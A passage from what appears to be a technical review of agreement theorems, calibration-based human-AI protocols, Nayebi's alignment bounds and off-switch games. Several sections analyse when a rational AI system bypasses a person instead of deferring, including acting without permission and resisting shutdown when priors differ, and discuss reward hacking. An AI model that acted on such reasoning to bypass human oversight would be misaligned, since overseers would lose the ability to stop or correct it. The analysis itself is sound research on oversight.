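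The result does not extend to every game. Morris and Shin describe a game in which players choose from a continuous range of conventions and want to match each other, and some conventions are better for everyone. The players can always adopt the best convention if they have common knowledge of which one it is. If they have only common p-belief, however close p is to 1, the only equilibrium has them take the same action regardless of which convention is best.

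### A measure for continuous quantities

The original results on common p-belief cover countable state spaces, whereas many estimates, such as those of a temperature or a price, vary continuously. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, introduce a measure that works in any probability space. (Their δ and ε have no connection with the (ε, δ)-agreement in Aaronson's theorem.)

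An event A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if two conditions hold. First, for each agent, there is an event that differs from B only on states with total probability at most δ · P(B), and the agent always knows whether that event has happened. Second, at most a fraction ε of B's probability lies outside A. When δ = ε = 0, this is ordinary common knowledge.

If two agents' posteriors are (δ, ε)-common knowledge and 3δ + 2ε ≤ 1, the posteriors differ by at most

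(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ),

which is never more than 2(δ + ε). In the 21-state example, B is the set of the first nineteen states. Each agent's cell contains one state too many, so δ = 1/19 and ε = 0. The bound is then 0.10, twice the actual gap. The theory also includes formulas for converting to and from a weak form of common p-belief. At p = 0.95, the conversion gives δ = ε = 1/19 and a bound of 0.15. For a single event in a finite model, the older 1 − p bound is therefore more informative.

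The new theory has other advantages. In a continuous model, the probability that a posterior has one exact value is usually zero, so Pawlowitsch and colleagues also allow approximate common knowledge that each posterior lies within some interval. Their definition is equivalent to an infinite list of approximate statements about what each agent knows of the other's knowledge. They say that weak common p-belief seems to have no such equivalence.

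They also give a bound that doesn't require such a list. Suppose each agent can predict the other's estimate of a quantity X with a squared error that averages at most ε over all states. Then the average squared difference between their estimates is at most 2√(ε · Var(X)). For an event with prior probability 1/2, the variance is 1/4. If each agent can typically predict the other's probability to within 0.01, ε is 0.0001, and their probabilities typically differ by at most 0.1.

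One level of prediction is enough here because the bound averages over all states. In the nine-state example, by contrast, the agents could predict each other perfectly at state 1 but not at every state. Pawlowitsch and colleagues also show that agents who keep learning, even over a noisy channel, reach this kind of approximate common information in the limit if they keep getting closer to it.

Pacuit and Yang generalise in another direction, giving versions of the 1 − p theorem for agents whose beliefs need not be probabilities. They use plausibility measures, which assign each event a degree of plausibility. The degrees need only a partial order, so some pairs of degrees may not be comparable. Probabilities are a special case, as are several other formal measures of belief. Their aim is to find out which properties of belief the theorem needs. One proof avoids multiplying probabilities,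 an operation that many of these measures lack.

### Lederman's four hidden premises

The results so far relax the assumption that the agents' opinions are common knowledge. Lederman keeps that assumption and relaxes the other common-knowledge assumptions built into Aumann's model. Each of his four premises can be true in the agents' actual state but false in another state that they cannot jointly rule out.

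His first premise is common knowledge of which prior the agents share. In one of his models, Evens and Odds consider six states and the event {2, 4, 6}. Evens always has a uniform prior. Odds has the same prior in states 1, 2 and 3, but in states 4, 5 and 6 his prior gives state 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other state 1/9.

| True state | Evens's cell | Evens's posterior | Odds's cell | Odds's prior | Odds's posterior |
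|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | uniform | 1/3 |
| 3 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | uniform | 1/3 |
| 4 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {4, 5, 6} | favours 5 | 1/3 |
| 5 or 6 | {5, 6} | 1/2 | {4, 5, 6} | favours 5 | 1/3 |

If the true state is 1, both agents have the uniform prior and update it correctly. But Odds cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens could not rule out state 4, where Odds has the other prior. Each agent's posterior is the same in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge, yet one is 1/2 and the other is 1/3. If Odds had the uniform prior in every state, Odds's posterior would be 2/3 in the last three states and would no longer be common knowledge.

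Even common knowledge that the agents share a prior does not guarantee agreement if they do not know which prior they share. In Lederman's second model, two people always have the same prior as each other, but which prior it is depends on the state. Their posteriors, 2/3 and 1/2, are common knowledge. He defends the possibility of such uncertainty by saying that he is not certain whether the uniquely rational prior, if there is one, makes it more or less than 50 per cent likely that spacetime is supersymmetric. Anyone who was certain would seem overconfident to him.

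The second premise is common knowledge that everyone conditions. Suppose Arnheim and Diotima have a uniform prior over six states, and the event is {1, 6}. Arnheim's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, so he always assigns the event 1/3. Diotima's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. In the first cell she conditions correctly and gets 1/2. In the second she should get 1/4, but she gives state 6 too much weight and gets 1/2 again. If the true state is 1, neither has made a mistake, yet they still disagree openly. Lederman concedes that this example is less troubling than the first, because the premise holds if people have common knowledge that they are rational and rationality requires conditioning.

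The third premise is common knowledge that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. Clarisse looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. When it measures 10 × 10 cm, she can rule out 11 × 10.5 but not 10.5 × 10.5. If it were 10.5 × 10.5, she could not rule out 11 × 10.5. So when it is 10 × 10, she knows that it is not 11 × 10.5 but does not know that she knows this. In Lederman's example, experimenters roll an eight-sided die to choose among such scenes, and Walter knows the set-up but sees nothing. Five of the eight outcomes show one of the most extreme rectangles, so Walter gives that event a probability of 5/8. Clarisse gives it 1/2 whatever she sees. The sets of outcomes that she cannot rule out overlap instead of forming a partition, so the averaging argument counts some outcomes more than once.

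The fourth premise is common knowledge that nobody updates on a falsehood. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and Ann's gauge is stuck at "on". She always trusts it, so she is certain the switch is on, while Ben has no evidence and assigns 1/2. If the switch is on, Ann's evidence is true and both have conditioned correctly on the same prior. Each may be certain of the other's probability, but Ben has no reason to change his, because Ann would have been just as certain if the switch were off.

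How far agents like Evens and Odds can disagree depends on how strongly they doubt each other. The proof of the 1 − p bound still works if there is a p-evident event throughout which they share a prior, condition on it and have the posteriors in question. The only other requirements are that each agent's information forms a partition and that each knows its own prior. In the model of Evens and Odds, the states {1, 2} are such an event for p = 2/3, because Odds gives them a probability of 2/3 and Evens is certain of them. The bound is then 1/3, and the actual gap is 1/6. If p were 0.95, the gap could be at most 0.05. Lederman's first two premises can therefore fail slightly without leading to wide disagreement. The proof does not cover Clarisse, because her information does not form a partition.

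### What a transcript or source code could supply

A person and a program that share a transcript or a log can come close to common knowledge of what each has reported. If each has read the log and is at least 95 per cent sure that the other has too, its contents are common 0.95-belief without further acknowledgements, as with the mediator's broadcast. *Uncommon Knowledge* argues that even information in plain view can fail to be common knowledge, and expresses doubt that anyone has explained how public announcements would create it. The approximate theorems make this less of a problem, because common p-belief is enough to keep posteriors close.

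However, a log of past reports does not show how either side would have responded to different evidence. If only states 1 and 2 had occurred so far, a complete record of Diotima's judgements would show her conditioning correctly every time. Her error would appear only in the other four states, and her behaviour there makes the open disagreement possible.

Published source code could fill this gap. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) models agents who may or may not know each other's strategies. The paper does not discuss source code, but its strategies are rules that fix an agent's action after every possible history, and a deterministic program's code does the same.

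They use the cooperative card game Hanabi to show why this knowledge matters even when players share a goal. If Ben knows Ann's strategy, he can learn something from her move. In the situation they study, Ann can make that move safely only if she knows that Ben will learn from it, so she must know that he knows her strategy. They also show that agents need common knowledge of strategies to solve the binary consensus problem, in which all agents must agree on one of two values.

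Code that both sides know to be public could thus establish much of Lederman's second premise for the program. It might also reveal the program's prior, if the program stores one explicitly. But in Lederman's models, as in most formal models of knowledge, an agent knows everything that follows from what she knows, so anyone who knew the code would know how the program would respond to every input. Real readers cannot work that out, especially for a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. The person also has no code to publish, so the program would still have to guess the person's prior and way of updating.

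Neither kind of record can guarantee that the evidence is true. A log can reproduce the readings of Ann's stuck gauge exactly, and code can process them correctly, even if the readings are wrong. Records of the gauge's past performance would help, because both sides could check how often its readings had been right. Clarisse could likewise publish all her judgements and the rule behind them, and still not know exactly which rectangle she was looking at or everything she could rule out.

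A shared interpretation of its contents is the hardest thing for a record to supply. Morris and Shin argue that common knowledge has firm foundations when logically competent agents share a state space, and with it a common "theory" of the world. Anything true in every state is then common knowledge. They contrast this with facts learned from fallible sources, which rarely become common knowledge.

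Suppose a program logs a probability of 0.9 that a software update is "safe", meaning that it will pass the tests. A person takes "safe" to mean that the update will not disrupt customers, and assigns that a probability of 0.6. Both have read the two numbers, and each knows that the other has. But the numbers are probabilities of different events, so the agreement theorems do not require them to match. The log could define "safe", but the two sides might also read the definition differently. Each side's reading of a public record is private information, and it partly determines what that side learns from the record.

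## Agreement protocols for humans and AI without a common prior

A record of predictions and outcomes shows how often each side has been right, whatever prior its predictions came from. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) prove an agreement theorem that relies on such a record in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*. They drop the common prior and the assumption that agents condition correctly, and require only that each side's predictions match observed frequencies. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also drops the common prior but keeps ideal Bayesian agents. His agents construct a common prior as they talk, and he calculates how much communication they need.

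### Calibration in place of rationality

In Collina and colleagues' main example, a doctor works with a predictive model, and a new patient arrives each day. The model receives the patient's data, while the doctor notices things that are hard to record, such as how the patient reacts to touch. The model predicts the outcome, a number between 0 and 1, and the doctor replies with another prediction. They take turns until two successive predictions are within ε of each other, and then the outcome is revealed. The patients need not come from any fixed distribution.

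A forecaster is calibrated if, among the occasions on which it says probability q, the event happens in a fraction q of them. Conversation calibration also takes account of what the other side has just said. In each round, take all the days on which the speaker says v immediately after the other side has said v′. The average outcome on those days must be v:

Σ (v − yₜ) = 0, summed over those days,

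where yₜ is the outcome on day t. (The full definition groups the other side's predictions into narrow intervals and allows a small error.) A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically. The condition is much weaker than Bayesian rationality, because it involves only the last two predictions and not the whole conversation.

Suppose the model opens by predicting a 0.6 chance of recovery on 100 days, and the two sides stop when their predictions are within 0.1 of each other. The doctor replies 0.8 on 50 of these days and 0.4 on the other 50. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, 40 patients in the first group recover and 20 in the second. The average squared error is 0.24 for the model's opening predictions and 0.20 for the doctor's replies. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the two sides' predictions, which is 0.2 every day.

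The conversation continues, because 0.2 is more than 0.1. When the doctor has said 0.8, the model repeats 0.8, so they agree. When the doctor has said 0.4, the blood results now change the model's prediction, to 0.6 for 25 patients and 0.2 for the other 25. If the model is also calibrated, 15 patients in the first group and 5 in the second recover, and the average squared error for these 50 patients falls from 0.24 to 0.20. The doctor then accepts the model's predictions.

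The general proof uses the same calculation. A calibrated reply has a lower average squared error than the prediction it answers, and the difference equals the average squared gap between the two. Because the average squared error can't fall below 0, the proof can bound the number of rounds the way Aaronson's proof bounded the number of messages.

Collina and colleagues prove that if both sides are conversation-calibrated, they reach ε-agreement on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the days within

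K ≤ 1 / (ε²δ − β(T))

rounds. Here T is the number of days, and β(T) is an error term that shrinks to zero as the record grows. In the limit this matches Aaronson's bound for Bayesians with a common prior. The predictions also become more accurate than either side's opening predictions, by an amount that grows with the number of rounds. For agreement within 0.1 on 90 per cent of days, the limit approaches 1,000 rounds.

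The guarantee requires a long record. With the learning algorithm that Collina and colleagues use, the number of days needed to guarantee agreement within twice the limit on rounds is proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³), which in this example is a billion before any constant factor. Like the limit on rounds, this is a worst case, and far fewer days may be enough in practice.

### What outcomes do that a common prior did

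In an earlier example, two agents started with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/10, read the same report, and could then disagree forever at 3/4 and 1/4. Conversation calibration rules out this lasting disagreement. Suppose they had the same exchange every day, one saying 3/4 and the other 1/4. For both to be calibrated, the event would have to happen on three-quarters of the days and on one-quarter of the same days. That is impossible, so at least one of them must be miscalibrated, and anyone can eventually tell which from the record.

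Outcomes thus replace the common prior, so the theorem does not help with questions whose answers nobody ever learns. It also guarantees agreement only on most days, not on any particular day. For two Bayesians who share a correct prior and see independent cases, Collina and colleagues extend the result to a single conversation. Every day is then statistically alike, so agreement on most days means that the two will probably agree on any given day.

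An AI system can ensure that it meets its half of the condition. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for converting any predictive model into one that is approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. The original model makes the opening prediction. A separate calibration algorithm makes each later prediction, using only the round, the interval containing the person's last prediction, and the outcomes of earlier days that reached the same point. For example, if patients recovered only 60 per cent of the time after the doctor said 0.8, the AI's reply will settle near 0.6 when the data are stable.

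This makes the method simple, but the later replies do not use the patient's data again, unlike the model's replies in the example above. If the doctor is already calibrated, the algorithm will tend to repeat the doctor's number and end the conversation. The result is still at least as accurate as the model's first prediction, because a doctor who is calibrated given that prediction has already made good use of it. However, the doctor's calibration is an assumption that the method cannot guarantee.

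Collina and colleagues also let the two sides exchange recommended actions instead of numbers. The sides agree when each expects the other's recommendation to yield a payoff within ε of the best available. The calibration condition here requires each side's forecasts to be right on average for every pair of recommendations. Agreement then takes at most about 1/(2εδ) + 1 rounds, or 51 when the tolerances ε and δ are both 0.1. Agreeing on actions takes fewer rounds than agreeing on predictions because each round of disagreement raises the average payoff by an amount proportional to ε rather than ε². The number of possible outcomes affects the length of the record but not the number of rounds.

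### Using what neither side knows alone

As the matching coins showed, two sides can agree without having combined their information. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore set a more demanding standard. They compare the final predictions with those of the best model in some class of models that could use both sides' data, even though neither side sees the other's.

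Each side must now do more than match frequencies and must also have what Collina and colleagues call no "conversation swap regret". On the days when one side predicts v after the other has predicted v′, its predictions must have a squared error at least as low as that of any model in its own class using its own data. This forces each side to reconsider its data in light of what the other has said.

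The accuracy guarantee also requires a condition on the problem itself. Whenever some joint model predicts better than a constant, at least one side must have a model of its own that predicts at least slightly better than a constant. If both conditions hold, the protocol produces predictions at least as accurate as those of the best joint model, apart from an error that shrinks over time.

Linear models satisfy the condition on the problem. A joint linear model is the sum of a part that uses the doctor's data and a part that uses the AI's. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the parts must be too. Collina and colleagues conclude that Bayesians who share a correct prior and reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear model of their combined data, whatever that prior is. The usefulness of this guarantee is limited by the class of models used for comparison.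 It is very weak for the two coins, because the best linear prediction of whether they match is 1/2.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which the two sides pool all their information if they exchange probabilities but not if they exchange actions. In a version with three coins, Alice sees the first and third and Bob sees the second. The probability that option A is right starts at 0.50. It then moves by 0.20, up if the first coin is heads and down if it is tails; by 0.15, up if the first two coins match and down if they differ; and by 0.10, up if the number of tails is even and down if it is odd.

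Suppose the coins show heads, tails, heads. Alice says 0.70, which tells Bob that the first coin is heads. Bob says 0.55, which tells Alice that the second is tails. Alice can work out the full answer, 0.45, and rejects option A. If they instead exchange only recommendations, Alice recommends A, and Bob does too because his estimate, 0.55, is still above one half. Bob would have recommended A whatever his coin showed, so Alice learns nothing and they settle on A. With these weights, the agreed action differs from the best one in a quarter of cases.

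Probabilities are useful here because Alice can decode them. Shi and colleagues show that she may infer the wrong coin if Bob is overconfident or shifts his probability towards the previous speaker's. They propose using a record of outcomes to correct such reports, and their tests on trained models support this.

### Building a common prior during the conversation

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree on M objectives. Each objective j has its own finite state space and a function fⱼ that scores every state between 0 and 1. His example is training language models on human ratings, where the objectives might be helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. The agents have different priors, but each knows how the others' information divides up the states.

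The agents reach ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement when, for every objective, the expected scores of any two agents differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. (The tolerances may vary between objectives.) Each agent calculates the expected score from its own prior and everything it has learned. Nayebi's algorithm deals with one objective at a time:

1. The agents announce their current expected scores, and each rules out the states in which it would have heard something different.
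2. They check whether a single prior could have produced all their current beliefs. If none could, they return to step 1.
3. Once such a prior exists, they adopt it and follow Aaronson's procedure until they approximately agree.

Finer partitions make step 2 easier to pass, because they leave fewer ratios of probabilities for a common prior to match. An agent who knew the exact state would impose no ratios at all. Nayebi's theorem is that the agents need a number of messages at most proportional to

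MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of states in the largest state space. For one objective and two agents, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The D term is the cost of finding a common prior, and the other term is the cost of agreeing once they have one.

The proof relies on the claim that agents who still disagree will soon send a message that surprises someone and refines a partition. This is true with a common prior but can fail without one. The two agents who read the same report can already predict each other's announcements, so no message rules out any state. No single prior can yield both 3/4 and 1/4 from the same information, so they never get past step 2. The theorem therefore seems to need another premise, for example that the agents have enough private information to keep surprising each other until a common prior fits.

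### What drives the cost

Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which say that for some objectives and priors the agents must exchange at least a certain amount of information. His general bound covers every possible protocol and is proportional to

MN² log(1/ε) bits.

For a single pair of priors, the distance ν between two agents' priors is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each state. For "smooth" protocols, which limit how far apart the agents' beliefs can be at the end relative to the start, the bound rises to MN²(ν + log(1/ε)).

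The strongest bound applies to a narrower class of protocols. Each bit may change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a constant factor, so nobody's beliefs jump abruptly. The agents must first establish a common prior, using a set of equations from earlier work by Hellman and Samet. Their partitions must also link every pair of states by exactly one chain. Under these conditions, the agents may need at least

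Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits,

where D is now the number of states in the smallest state space and Ω means "at least proportional to". The chain guarantees that a common prior exists, but the agents still have to identify it.

Suppose ten agents must agree on five objectives to within 0.05, the distance between their priors is 0.1, and 20 yes-or-no features describe each state, giving 2²⁰, or about a million, states. The expression MN²[Dν + log₂(1/ε)] is then about 52 million. The absolute figures are unreliable because the constant is unknown, but they show which quantities matter.

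| Change to the example | Value of the expression |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4 million |
| Agreement within 0.005 instead of 0.05 | 52.4 million |
| 10 objectives instead of 5 | 105 million |
| 20 agents instead of 10 | 210 million |
| 30 features instead of 20 | 53.7 billion |
| No distance between the priors | about 2,200 |

Closer agreement requires almost no extra communication. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Adding ten features multiplies it by about a thousand, because each feature doubles the number of states. Almost all of this communication is needed only because the agents have different priors.

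Nayebi describes his upper and lower bounds for this class of protocols as closely matching. They do match closely in their dependence on D, but the remaining term in the upper bound can be very large. With ten agents, N⁷ alone is ten million, compared with 100 for N².

### Agents with limited computing power

Real agents cannot update perfectly on each message. Nayebi's bounded agents, like Aaronson's, estimate expected scores from random samples and add some noise to their messages. He proves that they still reach agreement, but his upper bound on the time needed grows exponentially with the number of states and agents.

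Even a shared prior does not make the guarantee practical. Nayebi considers two agents with one objective and very loose tolerances of 1/2, and requires that an observer could not easily distinguish them from perfect Bayesians. His upper bound on the number of basic operations then has about 19 trillion digits, compared with 80 for the estimated number of atoms in the universe. This bound applies to one procedure and does not rule out bounded agents agreeing much faster.

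Nayebi's lower bound for sampling is better evidence of a real obstacle. If two priors differ by ν only because of one rare state, agents who rely on random sampling may need about 1/ν samples to notice the difference. Nayebi constructs a case in which ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states. If ν were e⁻⁵⁰, the agents would need about 5 × 10²¹ samples.

However, a difference of e⁻⁵⁰ between the priors can change an expected score between 0 and 1 by no more than e⁻⁵⁰, so the agents would already agree within any practical tolerance before drawing a sample. Finding the rare state on which they differ takes many samples. This may still be worthwhile if the state is a catastrophe, or if later evidence could make it likely.

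Nayebi concludes from these results that "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, is inevitable in large state spaces. The sampling bound supports only the narrower claim that random checks can miss rare states. It does not model a system that searches for states where the score is wrong. Such a search would make the missed states more dangerous, which supports his advice to concentrate oversight on the situations where errors would do the most harm instead of checking all situations equally.

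### From ideal agents to practice

Nayebi's other main recommendation is to align AI systems on a small set of objectives that people can agree on, because he argues that encoding "all human values" is intractable. But his bounds grow only in proportion to M, the number of objectives, so going from five objectives to 500 multiplies them by 100. They grow exponentially only if M does, for example if every state has its own objective. Whether human values are like that is a separate question. The worst-case bounds also don't account for overlap between objectives, such as when agreement about honesty settles much of what agents should think about privacy.

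In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) describes his framework as a best case, so anything inefficient there should be avoided in practice. The recommendation rests on this more general argument, which Nayebi calls his "operating principle" in a June 2026 talk with the same title as his later paper. He reasons that if unlimited computing power, perfect rationality and a willingness to cooperate are not enough, real agents can only do worse.

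The reasoning is sound if real agents face the same problem as the ideal ones. But the lower bounds show only that some objectives and priors are difficult. Real agents are less capable than Nayebi's ideal agents, but their problems may also be much easier.

For example, suppose a person and an AI system describe a task with 30 yes-or-no features, which gives over a billion states. If both consider the features independent, 30 probabilities describe each one's prior. Seven bits can give a probability to within one percentage point, so each can send its whole prior in 210 bits. If both are willing to adopt the average of their two probabilities for each feature, they have a common prior. With the priors 0.1 apart, the term Dν alone would exceed 100 million.

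The lower bound that applies to every protocol is also small for a single pair of agents. With one objective, two agents and a tolerance of 0.05, MN² log₂(1/ε) is about 17. The large figures come from the bound on protocols that establish a common prior in a particular way. Collina and colleagues avoid them by using outcomes instead of establishing a common prior, and their limit on rounds does not depend on the number of states.

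Nayebi accepts much of this. He says that the resources a protocol needs can grow exponentially when it cannot exploit extra structure or restrict the state space, and he recommends looking for such structure. His results are therefore a good argument against trying to match beliefs state by state across a large, unstructured space. Using them against a particular training method requires showing that its tasks resemble his difficult cases. There is some reason to worry that they might, since a system that optimises a score may seek out unusual states where its beliefs and the human's have never been compared.

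### When the human is mistaken

Nayebi's criterion measures how close the agents' expected scores are to each other, not how close they are to the truth. Suppose a person expects a software update to score 0.9 for safety, an AI system expects 0.3, and similar updates have averaged 0.3. The two would satisfy the criterion if the AI system moved to 0.9. A common prior does not prevent this, because the shared prior can be wrong.

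Collina and colleagues' conditions do prevent it, at least when similar cases recur. If the average outcome is 0.3, the person's estimate of 0.9 is not calibrated, and the record supports the AI system's estimate instead. For factual questions with known outcomes, calibration is therefore a better target than agreement alone. If the person never updates, the two may keep disagreeing, and the AI system would be right to keep its estimate.

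Checking forecasts against outcomes helps less when the objective itself is wrong. In Nayebi's account of alignment, agents estimate scores that are already fixed and that stand for what people prefer. Suppose a hospital scores treatments by how quickly patients leave, although it cares about whether they stay well. A doctor and an AI system could fully agree about which treatment scores best, and every discharge date could confirm their forecasts, while more patients had to come back. To notice the problem, the AI system would have to treat the score as evidence of what the hospital wants and remain uncertain about what else it wants.

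## Models of a human and an AI that share a payoff but not beliefs

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI system with this kind of uncertainty about what a person wants, and studies when the system would let the person turn it off. The system has one possible action, such as installing a software update. It can install the update at once, switch itself off, or propose the update and wait while the person either allows it or switches the system off. Installing the update is worth U to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the AI system has only a probability distribution over U.

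### Why an uncertain AI system waits

A rational person allows the update if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Without her, the AI system can get only the larger of its average, E[U], and 0. The advantage of waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0.

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. It is positive whenever the AI system thinks the update might help and might also do harm.

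Suppose the system assigns probability 0.7 to the update being worth 10 and probability 0.3 to it being worth −10. Installing it at once has an expected payoff of 4. Waiting has an expected payoff of 7, because the person will block the update if it is harmful. The difference of 3 is the expected loss she prevents.

Waiting helps only because her decision depends on U. If lightning switched the system off half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 2, and the system would do better to act at once. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only when e is below 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the toddler an off switch.

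The system's uncertainty also matters, because a system that was sure the update was worth 10 would gain nothing by asking a rational person and would lose by asking a fallible one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach similar conclusions for a system that learns a person's preferences from her choices. They add that if asking carries any penalty, a system certain of her preferences never asks.

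The person and the AI system in this game have the same prior over U, but she has seen more. The system initially favours installing the update. If she switches the system off, it can infer that U is negative, and it then agrees with her.

### When the AI system has private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI that each see something the other does not. Both are rational, they share a payoff and a prior, and the structure of the game is common knowledge. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, or rules of behaviour, that gives the highest expected payoff.

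In their File Deletion Game, a person wants an AI system to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI system knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

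| Person's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI system always waits for permission. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Both decisions are wrong when the code is legacy, because she refuses on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and agrees on version 2.0, where it fails. The AI system does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which no other pair of policies matches. A rational system with the same payoff as the person therefore bypasses her half the time.

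On version 2.0, the human would have stopped the code if she had known it was legacy code. She would still choose these policies in advance, because they give the best average result when neither side can tell the other what it has seen. If the AI could tell her the type of code, it could always defer to her, and the expected payoff would rise to 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that deference is simple in two extreme cases. If the AI system's observation adds no information about the state to the person's, the system can always defer to her. If her observation adds none to the system's, the system never needs to defer. These results hold even if neither the person nor the system knows the full state.

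Between these extremes, the AI system may defer less to a person who is better informed. In another version of the game, the person has one of three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is one of two types. If she can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI system should always wait, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the system should wait for one type of code and run the other without asking, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited.

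### How a little communication can reduce deference

When the AI system can send the person a message before either of them acts, adding another message to those available can never lower the best expected payoff, because the two sides could ignore it. But Garber and colleagues prove that it can make the AI system defer less. In some games, a single additional message takes the system from always waiting to almost never waiting.

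For example, suppose there are three operating systems and three types of code, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The person sees only the operating system, and the AI system sees only the code.

| Operating system | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

Without messages, the AI system should always wait. The person then allows the code on systems 1 and 2 but refuses it on system 3, for an expected payoff of 10/9. If the AI system ran X without asking, the payoff would fall to 1.

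The AI system now has a light that it can switch on or leave off. The light is most useful for telling the person whether the code is Y or Z, since a wrong choice between them greatly lowers the payoff on systems 1 and 2. If the light is on for Y and off for Z, no signal is left for X. The AI system therefore runs X without asking, for an average payoff of 1, and the overall expected payoff is 13/9. If it also deferred on X, X would have to share a signal with Y or Z, and the overall payoff would be 12/9. With a third signal, the AI system could identify every type of code and always defer, for a payoff of 14/9.

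When the AI system waits, the person can rule out the types of code it would have run without asking. A new message changes which types are worth grouping together, and the best new grouping may require the system to act alone in more cases. Garber and colleagues show that deference can also fall when the person ignores what waiting reveals, so her ability to learn from it doesn't fully explain the fall.

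These results concern the best possible policies in a single round with a rational person for whom attention takes no effort. Garber and colleagues leave open how often real situations resemble their examples. They also warn that the payoff may omit things the person cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff may not be the one she should want.

### When different beliefs act like different goals

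In all these games, the human and the AI hold different beliefs only because they have different information, so pooling it would remove the difference. Garber and colleagues leave the case of different priors to future work, and results in that case can be much worse for deference.

Suppose the two agents who read the same report on the project are an AI system and a person. Because their priors differ, the system still gives E a probability of 3/4 and the person gives it 1/4. The payoff from proceeding is 3 if E is true and −2 if it is false, so the system expects to gain 1.75 by proceeding and the person expects to lose 0.75. The system knows that she will switch it off if it waits, so it expects 0 from waiting. It therefore has a reason to bypass her, even though both want the project to go ahead only if E is true.

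The AI system learns nothing about E from her decision to switch it off, because it already knew that she would. Better communication would have restored deference in the File Deletion Game, but it would not do so here because neither side has any information left to share.

Benavoli and colleagues describe the problem with a formula that they take from Leonard Savage's theory of decisions. The value of an act x is

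V(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x(s)),

where the sum covers all states s, p(s) is the agent's probability for s, and u is its taste for the outcome that x produces there. Two agents with the same u but different p can rank acts differently. In this example, the AI system ranks proceeding and stopping exactly as it would if it held the person's probability of 1/4 but valued success at 9 and failure at −2/3:

(1/4 × 9) − (3/4 × 2/3) = 1.75.

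A difference in beliefs can therefore have the same effect on choices as a difference in goals. (A later section discusses what an observer can infer from such choices.)

Benavoli and colleagues credit Garber and colleagues with raising the problem, and describe them as assuming that the AI system and the human may hold different beliefs about the world. Garber's players share a prior, so their beliefs can differ only after they have made their observations. The formula applies whether or not the priors match, but exchanging enough information is guaranteed to bring the rankings together only when they do.

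According to Benavoli and colleagues, the problem arises when an AI system forms its own beliefs about the world and infers only the person's tastes from her choices. Their system instead learns V, the value she places on whole acts. Learning V would bring the system's ranking closer to hers but would also carry over her mistakes about the facts. They conclude that a theory is needed that treats the person and the AI as separate agents with different values for V. They suggest Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham's 2008 work on Bayesian coalitional games, which concern the agreements that groups can make under uncertainty, but leave applying it to future work.

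They propose a rule for shutdown itself that does not depend on shared beliefs. The AI system first compares acts by whether they comply with the person's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No expected gain from the project could outweigh an instruction to stop. The drawback is that the system would also stop when it was right about E. In their model the instruction arrives before the system acts, so the rule does not require the system to ask for one.

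### The prior-selection problem

Different priors can also cause trouble between AI systems. Suppose two designers agree on a welfare function, which scores outcomes for both of them together, and each builds a system to maximise it. If the designers give their systems different priors, the systems can still score badly on that function. Choosing priors that avoid this is called the prior-selection problem.

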